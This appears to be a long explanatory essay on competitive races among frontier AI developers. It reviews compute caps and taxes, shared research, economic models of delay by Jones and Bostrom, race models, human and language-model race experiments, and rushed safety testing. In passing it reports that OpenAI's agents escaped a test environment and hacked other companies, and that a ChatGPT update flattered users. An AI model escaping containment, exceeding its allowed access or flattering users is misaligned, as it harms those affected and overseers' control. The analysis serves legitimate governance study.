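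A national project needs the consent of only one government, but it can make an international race worse. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended developing artificial general intelligence through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Such a programme could end the competition among American companies, but the commission proposed it so that the United States would develop the technology before China.

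Concentrated power is the main danger of having fewer competing developers. When several developers compete, customers, employees and governments can turn to another if one behaves badly. A single project would have no competitors to copy better safety methods from, and whoever controlled it could gain great power over everyone else. Such a project would need much stronger public oversight than any developer has today.

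### Limits and taxes on computing power

Frontier models need very large numbers of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of these, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines from the Dutch company ASML. A small group of governments could therefore restrict the supply without any developer's consent.

The simplest measure is a cap on computing power. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposed a legal limit of 10^27 operations for training a model and a limit on operations per second for running one. A fixed cap loses its effect as researchers find ways to do more with less computing power. If the amount needed for a given ability halves every year, the cap has to halve every year too to hold that ability back. A cap also makes better algorithms more valuable, which increases the temptation to have AI design them.

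Lifland and colleagues instead propose controlling what developers use their computing power for. At least 70% might go to running models for outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Companies could keep competing to sell their existing models but would have little computing power to build better ones. Auditors inside the companies would check these percentages, and the government would adjust them if models still improved too quickly.

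A tax on computing power would make faster development more expensive without forbidding it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modeled this in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, where each competitor divides its spending between safety and performance. Performance determines who comes out ahead, and safety determines the probability of a disaster. When competitors are equal, a higher price for computing power improves safety only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does, because buying less computing power then reduces performance more than safety. If safety grows faster with spending, the tax makes a disaster more likely.

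They also found that a large enough subsidy to a single developer could make the probability of a disaster as low as a government liked. But subsidising a developer that was only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often reduced safety, whereas subsidising one that was much more safety-conscious usually improved it. This is probably because a modest subsidy makes a cautious developer more competitive without putting it far enough ahead to relax, so its rivals hurry to respond. A government would therefore need to know how much its favoured developer really cared about safety, and it could not rely on the developer's own account, because every developer would claim to care a great deal.

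### Shared research findings

A developer can share its research without anyone else's permission, so this measure is the easiest to start. Sharing findings about safety, such as a better way to detect deception, lowers the probability of a disaster but doesn't change the 80/20 split. But sharing findings about building more capable models helps the laggard catch up, which narrows the split as a transfer of money would.

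In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying new abilities. The agreement covers dangers and leaves each company's commercial methods secret. Lifland and colleagues would go further and make companies publish, with few exceptions, all the code and results from the computing power reserved for safety. A company that secretly used that computing power to build better models would then be giving its discoveries to its competitors.

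The weakness of open research is that it also makes every developer faster. A laggard that has caught up may start to hurry because it sees a chance of winning, and a leader may start to hurry because its advantage has shrunk. Published research also reaches Chinese developers, which leaves democracies less room to slow down. Researchers have built several formal models of whether open research calms a race or speeds it up.

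### How rivals could agree

The obvious objection to structural change is that it requires cooperation, and the race exists because cooperation is lacking. Developers that can't trust each other to run the same safety tests seem unlikely to share their profits or merge. Governments that want to win the race have little reason to create a shared project that gives none of them an advantage over the others.

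Advocates reply that a developer can support a common rule on speed for the same reason it can support binding safety rules. It can keep racing until the rule binds its rivals too, so it loses nothing while it waits. This would explain how the heads of companies that were racing in September could all endorse a slower pace within nine hours.

A government can also impose a rule on every company in its territory, so developers don't all have to agree. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require pacing now with almost no preparation. They also expect that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, which would have less advanced American models to learn from or steal. Cooperation could then grow in stages. Amodei began with evaluators because a company can admit them without waiting for its rivals, and because rivals will more readily accept a limit on the pace of development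 once outsiders can check that everyone is obeying it.

The reply is weaker for a developer that expects to win. In the example, two fast developers have equal chances, so both prefer the rule. If one of them expected to take more than about 71 of the 100 even when both were fast, its expected gain from the race would be more than 50 (70% of 71.4), and it would lose by accepting a rule that split the prize equally. Such a developer might still support a limit that kept it in front, a suspicion Karpf raises about Anthropic, but its weaker rivals would then have a reason to refuse the limit.

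## The case for leaving developers free to compete

The example with two developers leaves out what the public loses by waiting. In it, two careful developers get 50 each however long they take, but a patient who dies this year can't benefit from a cure that arrives next year. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued since 2023 that slowing AI causes deaths.

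Other opponents of restraint have different reasons. In *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), Andreessen's partner Ben Horowitz worries that a handful of companies will dominate the industry. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, fears that 1,200 state laws "clamping down on innovation" could cost America the AI race, according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026). When a friend asked the economist Tyler Cowen what could stop or significantly slow AI, he answered, "Not much." Fudenberg and Koh list both Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow, a fierce critic of large technology companies, among those who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents.

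Opponents of restraint make four claims between them: delay means more deaths and slower growth, rules protect incumbents, competition prevents any one developer from becoming too powerful, and early release exposes faults while they are small.

### What a delay costs

The economist Charles Jones weighed growth against the risk of human extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which he published in final form in 2024. He supposes that AI raises growth to *g* = 10% a year, but that each year of using it brings a probability δ of extinction. Society should go on using it as long as

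δ × *v* ≤ *g*,

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For Americans *v* is about 6, because economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. As people get richer, *v* rises, since they have more to lose by dying and less need of extra income. They should stop using the AI when *v* reaches *g*/δ.

With δ at 1%, people should stop using the AI when *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. People should then use the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing can't rise above a certain level, however high income gets, and people should stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4%.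 With δ at 2%, the stopping point is a *v* of 5, which Americans have already passed, so they should not use the AI at all.

Jones made up the 1% and 2% figures to illustrate the trade-off. In his second model, he avoids them by asking how large a one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking.

| Value of γ | Largest acceptable risk if growth rises to 10% | The same, if AI also halves the death rate |
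|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Longer lives would raise it much more, because a lower death rate benefits a person in the same way as a lower risk of extinction. The case against delay therefore depends more on medical progress than on economic growth.

Jones compares using AI with never using it, whereas pacing would only postpone it. His numbers still allow a rough estimate of the harm from a year's delay. If the economy grows by 2% instead of 10% for one year, people will be about 8% poorer in every later year than they would have been. With *v* at 6, that is about as bad as adding 1.3 percentage points to the risk of extinction (8% divided by 6). If AI would also cut the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, the harm from the delay is equivalent to another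 half a percentage point of extinction risk.

On these assumptions, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 1.8 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should therefore wait if they believe a year of safety work would remove a tenth of it, but someone who puts it at 1% should not wait even if waiting would remove the risk entirely. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option of a pause to Jones's model and, after a correction in 2025, also finds that pausing is sometimes best.

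The 10% growth rate may be too high. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that the tasks AI can't yet do will hold back the whole economy, like weak links in a chain. He thinks growth could eventually exceed 5% a year, but that this would take decades. At 5%, a year's delay would leave people about 3% poorer, and that part of the loss from delay would fall from 1.3 points to 0.5. Jones became a paid employee of Anthropic in June 2026, after finishing the article.

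### Bostrom's timing model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts medicine at the centre of the argument. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) starts from the 170,000 people who die every day. People alive now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching it at once would therefore raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it would kill everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

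Bostrom then lets safety work reduce the danger over time. Each year of waiting costs about 2.5% of people their lives, but makes the eventual launch less likely to kill everyone else. The best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best course is to launch immediately. These are some of the delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives:

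| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk halves every year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

If safety work achieves nothing, waiting is pointless at all three levels of risk. The case for waiting therefore depends mainly on how much researchers can accomplish in an extra year, which nobody has measured.

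Bostrom counts only people alive today and stresses that a full answer would have to consider more. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. In one of Jones's examples, a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for AI that made those generations live twice as long. But this again compares having AI with never having it. A year's delay would take almost nothing away from a very long future, so concern for future people strengthens the case for waiting whenever waiting makes AI safer.

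The practical advice in Bostrom's paper is more mixed than Haggstrom suggests in *Full speed ahead*, which condemns the paper as an argument for accelerating AI. Bostrom would move quickly until developers can build superintelligence, then pause for some months or a few years before fully deploying it, because researchers learn most when they can study the real system. A developer with a rival three months behind could hardly take such a pause alone. Bostrom's model is therefore a poor argument for unrestrained competition, even if one accepts all its assumptions.

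The case for free competition is stronger against a badly designed pause than against a well-designed one. Bostrom warns that officials might demand paperwork that makes nobody safer, or exempt military projects. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during a pause, causing AI to advance explosively once the pause ended. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) argues, by contrast, that slower, smoother development would be faster in the long run. This could be true if a disaster would otherwise lead governments to ban the technology for years.

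### Whom the rules protect

Sacks expects regulation to favour the companies that ask for it. Economists use the term regulatory capture for regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. In August he called proposed safety standards a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). FINRA is the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Sacks thinks voluntary standards would become compulsory and disadvantage open models, which anyone can download and run.

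Compliance costs could plausibly favor large developers. An audit that costs $5 million takes 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.01% of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. Some rules, such as requirements to monitor users or recall faulty models, would hurt open models even if compliance were cheap, because a developer can't monitor people who run its model on their own computers or recall the model after finding a fault.

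But large companies often fight regulation. Sacks himself and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg helped persuade President Trump not to sign an order that would have set up government testing of advanced models, according to a May report, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). An incumbent can benefit from having no rules as well as from rules that suit it. Amodei replied to Sacks and his allies that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as slowing technology down (*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, Fortune, 2026).

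The danger of regulatory capture is a good reason for safeguards such as revenue thresholds and randomly assigned evaluators. It would justify having no rules only if every workable rule did more to exclude competitors than to prevent harm.

A limit on speed deserves more suspicion than an audit does. In the example, the limit would raise each developer's expected payoff from 35 to 50, and cartels also make agreements to enrich their members. The developers here gain by avoiding a disaster rather than by overcharging customers, but outsiders may find it hard to tell the difference.

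Whether a limit protects the leading developer depends more on its design than on who proposes it. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, a leader that is far enough ahead of safety research stops, while the company behind it races until it catches up. A law that worked this way would reduce the leader's advantage, whereas a freeze on every developer would preserve it, which is what critics of Anthropic's plan fear.

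### Competition as a check on power

Horowitz considers open-source AI critical for security and competition. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models, also says in *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) that the industry needs competition rather than consolidation. Both men have a business interest in this view, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that interest. Competition lets customers and employees switch to another developer, and a group that tried to seize power with its AI would face opponents with AI of their own.

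Bostrom adds that attempts to stop AI could themselves concentrate power. A government might need extensive surveillance to enforce a ban, and a national security exemption would move the work into secret military projects.

However, a race can end competition among developers. The leader in the example takes 80 of the 100, and a developer whose AI was improving itself might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. In that case, a common rule that kept four developers roughly level would spread power more widely than a race that one of them won. Having more developers also creates more chances for something to go wrong. If each of ten developers independently had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18%.

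A speed limit leaves the number of developers unchanged, so fear of concentrated power is a weaker objection to it than to a merger or a single national project.

### Early release and resilience

Early release lets millions of people find faults that a company's own testers would miss. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations. A team that runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but a service with ten million conversations a day will produce it about ten times on the first day. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. The company's tests had not stopped the release, but users noticed the problem within days and OpenAI withdrew the update.

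Releasing models early and fixing the faults that customers find works well when users can see the fault and the company can reverse it. It works badly for an open model that people have already downloaded, or for a model that helps build its successor before any customer has used it. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, so waiting for customers to find the fault would not have helped. Developers also don't have to race to release early, since they can sell their current models and learn from their users while delaying training of the next one.

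As a broader alternative to restraint, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to build resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They favor this approach because nobody can predict all the harms AI will bring. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species or a superintelligence. They expect AI to spread over decades because businesses and public institutions change slowly.

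Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often lacks the information to distinguish a phishing email from ordinary marketing, because the difference depends on who sends it and why. Email filters and secure logins can stop phishing whichever model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that allowing only a few companies to offer powerful models would make society more fragile, because a flaw in one model could affect everybody at once.

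Their argument is convincing for harms that build up gradually and leave people able to respond, but it depends on AI spreading slowly. More than a year after they wrote, OpenAI's agents hacked other companies before those agents had spread through the economy at all. Resilience also takes time to build, since banks and hospitals have to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers do. Slowing frontier development would give them more time, so a government could reasonably do that and build resilience too.

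### Sacks's challenge

In September, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that a refusal would expose their plan as a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick (Berkowitz). Critics had made a similar argument in July, when employees of frontier developers asked for pacing tools. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes a former Microsoft executive who wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." Some supporters of regulation agreed that companies should start at once, including the sponsors of the main state AI laws, who urged them to slow down in a joint statement on 3 September (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026).

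A company's refusal to slow down alone would prove less than Sacks suggests. In the example, a company would refuse whether it sincerely believed its own haste added 15 percentage points to the chance of disaster or cared only about keeping out competitors.

The challenge is much fairer to a company that calls the danger extreme. Fudenberg and Koh found that profit-seeking companies race when the risk is low but pace themselves, without any government intervention, when it is high enough. At intermediate levels of risk, they may settle into either pattern, so a company that is sincere about the danger may race because its rival does. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, since it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that today's leads are only a few months.

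Anthropic and OpenAI have delayed some of their work before any law required it. Those delays are weeks or months long, which fits Bostrom's estimate of how long a leading developer can delay without losing its lead.

Cowen has also tested the sincerity of people who fear AI by asking them for predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replies that such people have mostly given him optimistic advice about AI companies, such as to buy shares in Nvidia. This advice is consistent with their fears, because a technology can be both profitable and dangerous, and nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. A more revealing test of a developer's sincerity would be whether it supports a rule that makes it wait while smaller rivals catch up.

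## Does competition make developers take more risk?

The remedies described so far are based on the assumption that rivalry makes developers less careful. If that is wrong, a smaller prize or a limit on speed would delay useful technology without making anyone safer. Researchers have examined the assumption with mathematical models, laboratory games and a survey of experts, and journalists have documented several hurried releases.

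### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes an early formal model of an AI race, which others have since extended. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

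A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and his co-authors call *e* "enmity". When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care which team wins, and when *e* is 1, it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount δ raises its chance of winning by δ/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it also makes a disaster more likely by δ in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. These effects balance when

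*s* = µ / (*en*),

so more teams or more enmity mean less safety. If µ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

When the teams can see one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. With *e* at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead won't choose a safety level above 0.3, because the second team could then gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking. At that level, the probability of disaster is 70%. The risk is therefore highest when the race is close.

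The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *e* is 1 and µ is 2, which means that differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as abandoning all precautions:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams do not always increase the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than precautions, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. For two teams with full information, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers that risk from 42% to 23%, which supports the case for a smaller prize.

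The model assumes that competition is dangerous, so it can't be used as evidence for that claim. In the model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety because it would win anyway. A real company without rivals might still hurry because it wants revenue or underestimates the danger.

Armstrong and his co-authors' result about information also depends on their assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck and find that public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge, because competitors that discover they are far apart have less reason to race. Public knowledge is more dangerous only when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. They cite the Manhattan Project, which the United States pursued partly because it didn't know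 how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

### A crowded industry

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If more companies split the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its share into speed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

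They also find that a company can expect to gain from building AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, it can expect AGI to do it more harm than good even if it wins, but it races anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt the company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain how executives can sincerely warn about a technology while spending billions to develop it.

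Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of companies is above the same critical number. Extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few companies, because the companies spend some of them on precautions, but they make AGI more dangerous when the industry is crowded. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe if only a few developers remained.

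Fudenberg and Koh's model gives more reason for hope, since the companies in it pace themselves when the risk is high enough. The length of a race also matters. *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*, by Han, Santos and colleagues, summarises simulations in which companies that skip precautions always win short races but win long ones only when the risk is low. Han and colleagues point out that the data needed to estimate these risks is usually missing early in a technology's development, when regulators most need it.

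### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company competing against one other. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more points at once:

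| Points for the round | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had been unsafe half the time faced a risk of 30%.

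These rules make complete safety hard to sustain. In a race of the expected nine rounds, two players who are always safe get 59 points each. A player who is unsafe once against an always-safe rival wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 points, even in the 90% group.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would act more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that each person's general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People acted unsafely somewhat more often in the 10% group, which the researchers added later.

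When the researchers explored the data further, they found that players responded to each other. If a player had been safe in the previous round, a rival's unsafe move in that round raised the player's odds of now making an unsafe choice by about 83%, enough to turn a 50% chance into 65%. Falling behind had a smaller effect. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%.

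The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. The effect is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out each player's first choice (*p* = 0.113). After a player had been unsafe, the estimated effect reverses, with players who were ahead more likely to be unsafe again. In the type of analysis the researchers registered in advance, the effects of falling behind and of the rival's last move both narrowly miss significance.

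A more basic limitation is that every participant had a rival. The experiment shows how people respond to a competitor's moves, but not whether they would have taken fewer risks without a competitor. Testing that would have required another group of participants working alone towards the same prize.

### The same game with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the game. They compared 60 records of play from each of seven models with 340 from the human experiment.

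| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but people varied much more than any one model did. Software sorted the records into eleven common patterns. The human records included all eleven, while every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. The models also reacted to different things. The best predictor of the next move was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models.

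Instructions to the models had a larger effect than any of these factors. When the researchers told a model that its company's executive was risk-loving rather than very cautious, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among human players, appetite for risk had almost no relation to unsafe play. The models' results suggest that the same competitive incentives can produce very different conduct, depending on who decides and what they have been told to value.

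It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The most thorough check used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven. The model correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of questions about how a move changed the state of the race.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with more players, which are relevant to the prediction that extra teams increase danger. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano's rate stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither model became steadily less safe as rivals were added, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these races don't isolate the effect of adding rivals.

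Laboratory games can show whether an incentive is enough to change behaviour when everything else stays the same, but not how large the effect would be in a company, where decisions take months and involve boards, lawyers and engineers who may object. The games also leave out harm to others, because a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. A developer might take more risk than the players because others would bear most of the harm, or less because it has a reputation and a business to lose.

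### What experts believe

Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance that competitive dynamics would lead to catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6%. Each expert rated only risks within their own expertise, dividing 100 percentage points for each risk among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds of the survey.

The 95% confidence interval for the chance of catastrophe runs from 12.0% to 21.6%. It measures how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, but those experts could all be wrong in the same direction. Saeri and colleagues caution that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried.

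The survey has a more serious problem as evidence of cause and effect. Its definition of competitive dynamics described a race as "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems", so the experts were judging how much harm a dangerous race would do, not whether competition makes developers careless. Their answers are a good reason to investigate that question, but they can't settle it.

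### Hurried releases

The conduct of real companies is more direct evidence, although most cases have several possible explanations.

The best-documented case is OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024. In a *Washington Post* report carried by the Sun Journal, three people said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush a new test for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* adds that the company fitted the tests into one week, and that a member of its preparedness team admitted the schedule had been "squeezed".

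OpenAI presented the model on 13 May, a day before Google's annual developer conference, so competition probably influenced the date. But The Decoder suggested that managers might simply have thought the risks of current models were overblown. Both could be true, since OpenAI may have chosen the date because of Google's event and kept to it because managers saw little danger.

In early 2025, OpenAI and Google each released an AI product before publishing its safety report. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research, a tool that compiles reports from the web, weeks after releasing the tool. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was still missing on 2 April, when a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". If Google's account is right, competition may have delayed the report without shortening the tests. Outsiders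 couldn't check this while the report was missing.

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that OpenAI had allowed six months for testing GPT-4, and that it was now trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI.

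This looks like what the theory predicts, because OpenAI began testing GPT-4 before ChatGPT's success drew many competitors into the market. But automated tests may also have sped up the work, and a modest update to a familiar model may need less testing than a new model. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson referred it to the company's updated *Preparedness Framework*. That policy makes allowance for less careful rivals, so the company at least expects that competition may affect its precautions.

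Anthropic weakened several of its safety and security commitments before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #56*. The timing suggests that the commitments would have delayed the release. It doesn't show that Anthropic weakened them because of competitors, since a company with no rivals would also lose revenue by waiting.

Developers delayed other releases. Amodei said in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*). In September, OpenAI also decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Governments can also affect release timing. In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*).

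These delays show that companies sometimes wait despite competition, but they might have waited even longer without it. The public record is also a biased sample. Unhappy employees tell journalists about rushed tests, and companies announce delays that make them look responsible, but people have little reason to publicise a release that went to plan.

The cases make it likely that competition sometimes shortens safety work at frontier developers, but they don't show how often or by how much. The evidence from other industries is firmer because investigators could question staff and read internal documents, as they did after the Uber and Boeing crashes. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could produce similar evidence if the court orders the company to hand over its internal schedules.

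### How to settle the question

Researchers could record a developer's planned tests in advance and see which ones it cuts when a competitor launches unexpectedly. Simply comparing how long developers test their models before and after a rival's launch would be misleading, because a company may bring forward the release of a model it has already finished testing. The record should include the hours testers work as well as the number of days testing takes, since automation can shorten a test without making it less thorough. Embedded evaluators could collect this information and publish it once it was no longer commercially sensitive.

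The number of releases limits how small an effect such a study could detect. Suppose that four developers each release six models a year, that half of these releases closely follow a rival's launch, and that test periods typically vary by about 15 days around their average. Researchers would then need about 32 releases, or 16 months of data, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-day cut in testing caused by a rival's launch. Detecting a 5-day cut as reliably would take about 280 releases, or almost 12 years of data.

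Researchers could get an answer sooner by repeating the race game in a laboratory, with some participants playing alone and others competing for a smaller prize. This would show whether rivalry itself makes people less careful, but only the companies' own records could show how much rivalry changes their testing.

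## Do safety rules work if developers still choose their own speed?

Safety rules can make racing less dangerous but also more tempting. In the example with two developers, suppose that better testing halves every probability of disaster. A fast developer with a careful rival can now expect 74 (92.5% of 80), so its gain from being fast rises from 18 to 24. The gain is the same if its rival is already fast. Both developers therefore still race, and each can expect 42.5. A regulator would now need a fine above 24 to stop them.

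The example may understate the problem because it offers only two speeds. Developers that are already fast can't go faster still when the technology becomes safer. Real companies can, much as some cyclists take more risks when they wear a helmet, a response called risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model in which a safety breakthrough reaches every company, and competition then cancels the whole benefit because each company accepts more risk to outperform its rivals. The exception is a company so close to the limit of what it can build that further performance would be prohibitively expensive. It can't turn extra safety into speed, so the public keeps the full benefit. A modest safety improvement may therefore help most when developers are already reckless.

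### Speed, knowledge, hazard and prize

The economist Li Gan has tried to estimate how much of a safety gain would be lost to racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. In the baseline, racing developers put 50% into capability research and 5% into safety research, and the period lasts 18 months.

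Computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do, and better models speed up research. Progress therefore accelerates. The first half of the distance takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A developer that halves its research share to 25% is delayed by only four months, from 18 to 22, because it does the later work with more computing power.

Safety knowledge builds up and makes every later model less dangerous. After a year of safety research at the baseline rate, a model of any given capability is 64% less hazardous than it would otherwise have been. Half of this learning comes with time alone, and the other half grows with the square root of the computing power spent on safety. Raising safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25% therefore makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast.

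Hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe would occur. Some of it comes from having a capable model in use, and some from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Delay gives researchers more time to learn before each advance, but it also exposes people to existing models for longer. If the hazard over the whole period adds up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). In the baseline, *H* is about 1.39, which gives a probability of 75%. A catastrophe at any of the three developers would destroy what all of them stood to gain.

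If there is no catastrophe, every developer keeps a business of some value, and one of them also wins a prize. The prize makes up half of everything at stake. Arriving early improves a developer's chances of winning it but doesn't guarantee it: a developer one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time.

### What a month's delay must achieve

Suppose that all *N* developers arrived a month later, and that this would cut the total hazard by *V*. If only one of them waits, the hazard falls by about *V*/*N*, because it runs one of *N* equally dangerous projects. A cut of 0.01 in the hazard raises its expected payoff by about 1%, so the developer can compare this benefit directly with what it loses by waiting:

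- It receives everything a month later, which costs it *r*, the monthly discount rate.
- It falls behind its rivals. Its chance of winning drops by *k* × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*), where *k* measures how much a month's head start matters. As a fraction of everything the developer can expect, this loss is *k*(*N* − 1)*p*/*N*, where *p* is the prize's share of the total at stake.

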